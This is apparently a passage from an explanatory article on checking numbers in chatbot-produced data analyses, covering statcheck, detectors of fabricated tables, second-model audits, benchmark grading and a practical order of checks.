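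3. It compares the two p-values, allowing for rounding, and reports a gross error if only one of them is below 0.05, the usual limit for statistical significance.

In this format, the correlation between income_2024 and satisfaction is r(4) = .98, where 4 is the number of households minus two. The correct p-value is about 0.0004. If a chatbot wrote "p = .04", statcheck would report an inconsistency, and if it wrote "p = .40", statcheck would report a gross error. But statcheck would accept "r(4) = .97, p = .001", even though that is the result for the 2023 incomes.

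A check that recalculates p-values has to allow for rounding in the reported test statistic. *Willingness to Share Research Data* gives the example "t(15) = 2.3; p = 0.034". Recalculating from exactly 2.3 gives a p-value of 0.0362, which doesn't match. But the unrounded statistic could be anywhere from 2.25 to 2.35, which puts the p-value anywhere from 0.033 to 0.040, so 0.034 is not an error.

*The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015) used statcheck to check more than 250,000 p-values. Half of the papers that used significance tests had at least one inconsistent p-value, and one in eight had a gross error. Such errors are therefore not a sign that a chatbot wrote the text.

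The program statcheck can wrongly flag one-tailed tests, which look for an effect in only one direction, and p-values corrected for multiple testing. It also misses results that aren't in the format it expects. In *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell*, Böschen (2024) lists reasonable results that the program can't process properly and cites a sensitivity of only 0.52.

#### Using these checks on AI-written text

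Both tests work on any text that includes the necessary numbers, so a user can ask a chatbot for the sample size, test statistic and degrees of freedom. But as Alfaqeeh and colleagues point out, such tests check only whether the numbers are consistent with each other. A misattributed mean will usually pass, because it is the correct mean of something else in the data.

Entirely invented tables may be easier to detect. In *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) had GPT-4o write 976 research papers with made-up results and compared their tables with those in 1,012 papers by people. Neighbouring values in the human tables more often formed meaningful differences or percentage changes. The researchers trained a classifier on this and other features. Given one fabricated and one human paper, it would rate the fabricated one as more suspicious 98.7% of the time, or 88.3% when GPT-5.2 wrote the fabricated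 one. The classifier scores whole papers, so it can't identify which number is wrong.

Developers can also build checks into a chatbot. *ERATTA* (Roychowdhury, Krema and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for company data that checks whether every number in a reply appears in the retrieved data. The check would accept a 45 attributed to the wrong item if 45 appeared anywhere in that data.

Another of its checks compares words such as "increase" and "decrease" in the reply with those in the question. If someone asked how much income fell in 2024, "It fell by $2,000" would pass, although income rose.

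### Asking a second model

Nguyen and Bagci also gave finished papers and their data to AI auditors, which had to recompute every number. These are the results for the 122 numbers that people had recomputed by hand:

| Check | Errors caught (of 16) | Correct numbers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, asked to flag errors | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, flagging anything at least 50% likely to be wrong | 9 | 3 |
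| Claude Opus 5.5 with a lower threshold | 12 | 10 |
| Rerunning the recipes | 14 | 27 |
| Recipes and Opus with the lower threshold | 16 | 31 |

Together, the two methods caught all 16 errors because they missed different ones. Opus overlooked some numbers and accepted rounding errors, while the recipes sometimes measured the wrong quantity. But the researchers chose the lower threshold after seeing the results, so Opus might do worse on new papers. False alarms are also more frequent here than they would be in a random sample, because the 122 numbers included every correct number that the recipe check had flagged.

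A second model is most useful when it works independently, with the question and the data but not the first model's answer or code. An earlier auditor who could read the recipes judged 40 numbers wrong. A new audit without the recipes disagreed about 17 of them. In about ten cases, the first auditor had relied on a recipe that calculated a slightly different quantity.

Asking a model to review its own answer is an even less independent check. Rosidi gave the model its own answers and told it to verify everything for a presentation to executives. In one review, the model corrected a row count but approved a backwards conclusion. In another, it changed a right answer to a wrong one. These are anecdotes from three small datasets, but they resemble Qwen3-8B's repeated recounts of the same 19 rows.

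Asking a model for an overall score is also a poor test, and less useful than asking for a list of specific discrepancies. Nguyen and Bagci changed five numbers in each of 60 papers so that they contradicted the rest of the text, then had three Claude models review the papers. More than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, but the average score fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100. For two of the models, scores varied more than that between two reviews of the same unchanged paper.

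### How benchmarks decide that an answer is right

The accuracy figures for chatbots depend on similar checks. Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, had an agent repeat the analyses in 20 published studies of American cancer records. They counted a number as reproduced if it was within 5% of the published one and as close if it was within 10%. They marked claims in words only as pass or fail. The agent reproduced 77.4% of 2,190 claims.

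A 5% tolerance would accept three of the five wrong means for income_2024. In thousands of dollars, these are 46, 48 and 45, which is the mean for 2023. It would reject 41 and 52. A mistake that passes this check can fail it when the question is about a change. Using 46 instead of the correct 47 makes the rise from 2023 look like $1,000 instead of $2,000, an error of 50%.

A claim can fail even when the agent made no mistake. The agent didn't reproduce 420 claims, and Liu and colleagues attribute 251 of these failures to data problems, such as records that are no longer available, and 48 to the agent. They suspect that they extracted or graded 20 of the claims incorrectly.

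Matching numbers is also not enough when the question asks for a conclusion. *StatABench* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared answers directly for multiple-choice and numerical questions, but used an LLM judge for questions that needed interpretation. The judge accepted replies that stated the right conclusion or gave results that allowed only that conclusion. It rejected replies that stopped at a conditional such as "if significant, then".

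The researchers examined 38 questions that DeepSeek-V3 got wrong and Qwen2.5-72B got right. In nine, DeepSeek-V3 ran the right analysis but drew a wrong or unsupported conclusion, which a check of the numbers alone would have missed. In six others, the answer was in the wrong format, so formatting errors can also lower a score.

LLM judges make mistakes too, and the choice of judge matters. Zhu and colleagues compared three candidate judges with human raters on long reports, measuring agreement with kappa, which is 0 for agreement by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.51, GPT-5 0.25 and Grok-4 0.19. Gemini's average scores were within two points of the human averages on a 100-point scale, so it was more reliable for comparing systems than for grading a single report.

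Scoring only the final answer misses errors in the working. Nearly half of Qwen3-8B's flawed responses about Wikipedia tables still ended in the right answer. On a hypothesis-test question from Ni and colleagues, 82 of 100 runs interpreted the result correctly but only 72 had the right numbers, so at least ten combined a correct interpretation with a wrong number.

### Do people notice the errors?

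In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and Althoff (2023) watched 22 analysts check AI-generated analyses. The analysts could see explanations, code, charts and interactive data tables, and their experience with programming and analysis tools affected how they used this information. The study was qualitative, so it is better evidence of how analysts check results than of how often they succeed.

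People can't reliably spot an invented table by looking at it. Huang and colleagues showed three computer science PhD students 25 invented tables and 25 real ones, without the surrounding text. The students' answers gave an AUC of 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With only three volunteers, this is a rough estimate.

People do much better when they recompute numbers from the raw data. In Nguyen and Bagci's study, two team members independently recomputed the same 50 numbers and agreed on 47. They also found two errors that both AI auditors had approved. But recomputing takes time and requires access to the data.

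### A practical order of checks

The cheapest checks come first:

1. Check which column, rows and definition the answer uses. Both errors that got past the recipe check involved the wrong quantity, as did the delivery time of 2.6 days. Software can confirm that a column exists, but not that it is the one the user meant.
2. Check the row count and the total as well as the mean. The faulty join in the price-index example doubled the number of households but left the mean at 47.
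3. See whether the figures fit together. This takes seconds and can reveal a missing row, as with the satisfaction score of 3.20.
4. Compare the conclusion with the output, since DeepSeek-V3 drew the wrong conclusion from a correct analysis in nine of the 38 failures. If the answer compares groups, try the same question on identical groups first.
5. Rerun the code on the original file in a new session and compare every number in the reply with the output. Reruns caught 14 of 16 errors in the agents' papers. If the chatbot didn't use code, ask it to answer again with code.
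6. For important answers, give a second model only the question and the data. In the same test, an independent audit and the reruns caught all 16 errors together. If no second model is available, repeat the question in several new conversations, which can expose random mistakes but not shared ones.
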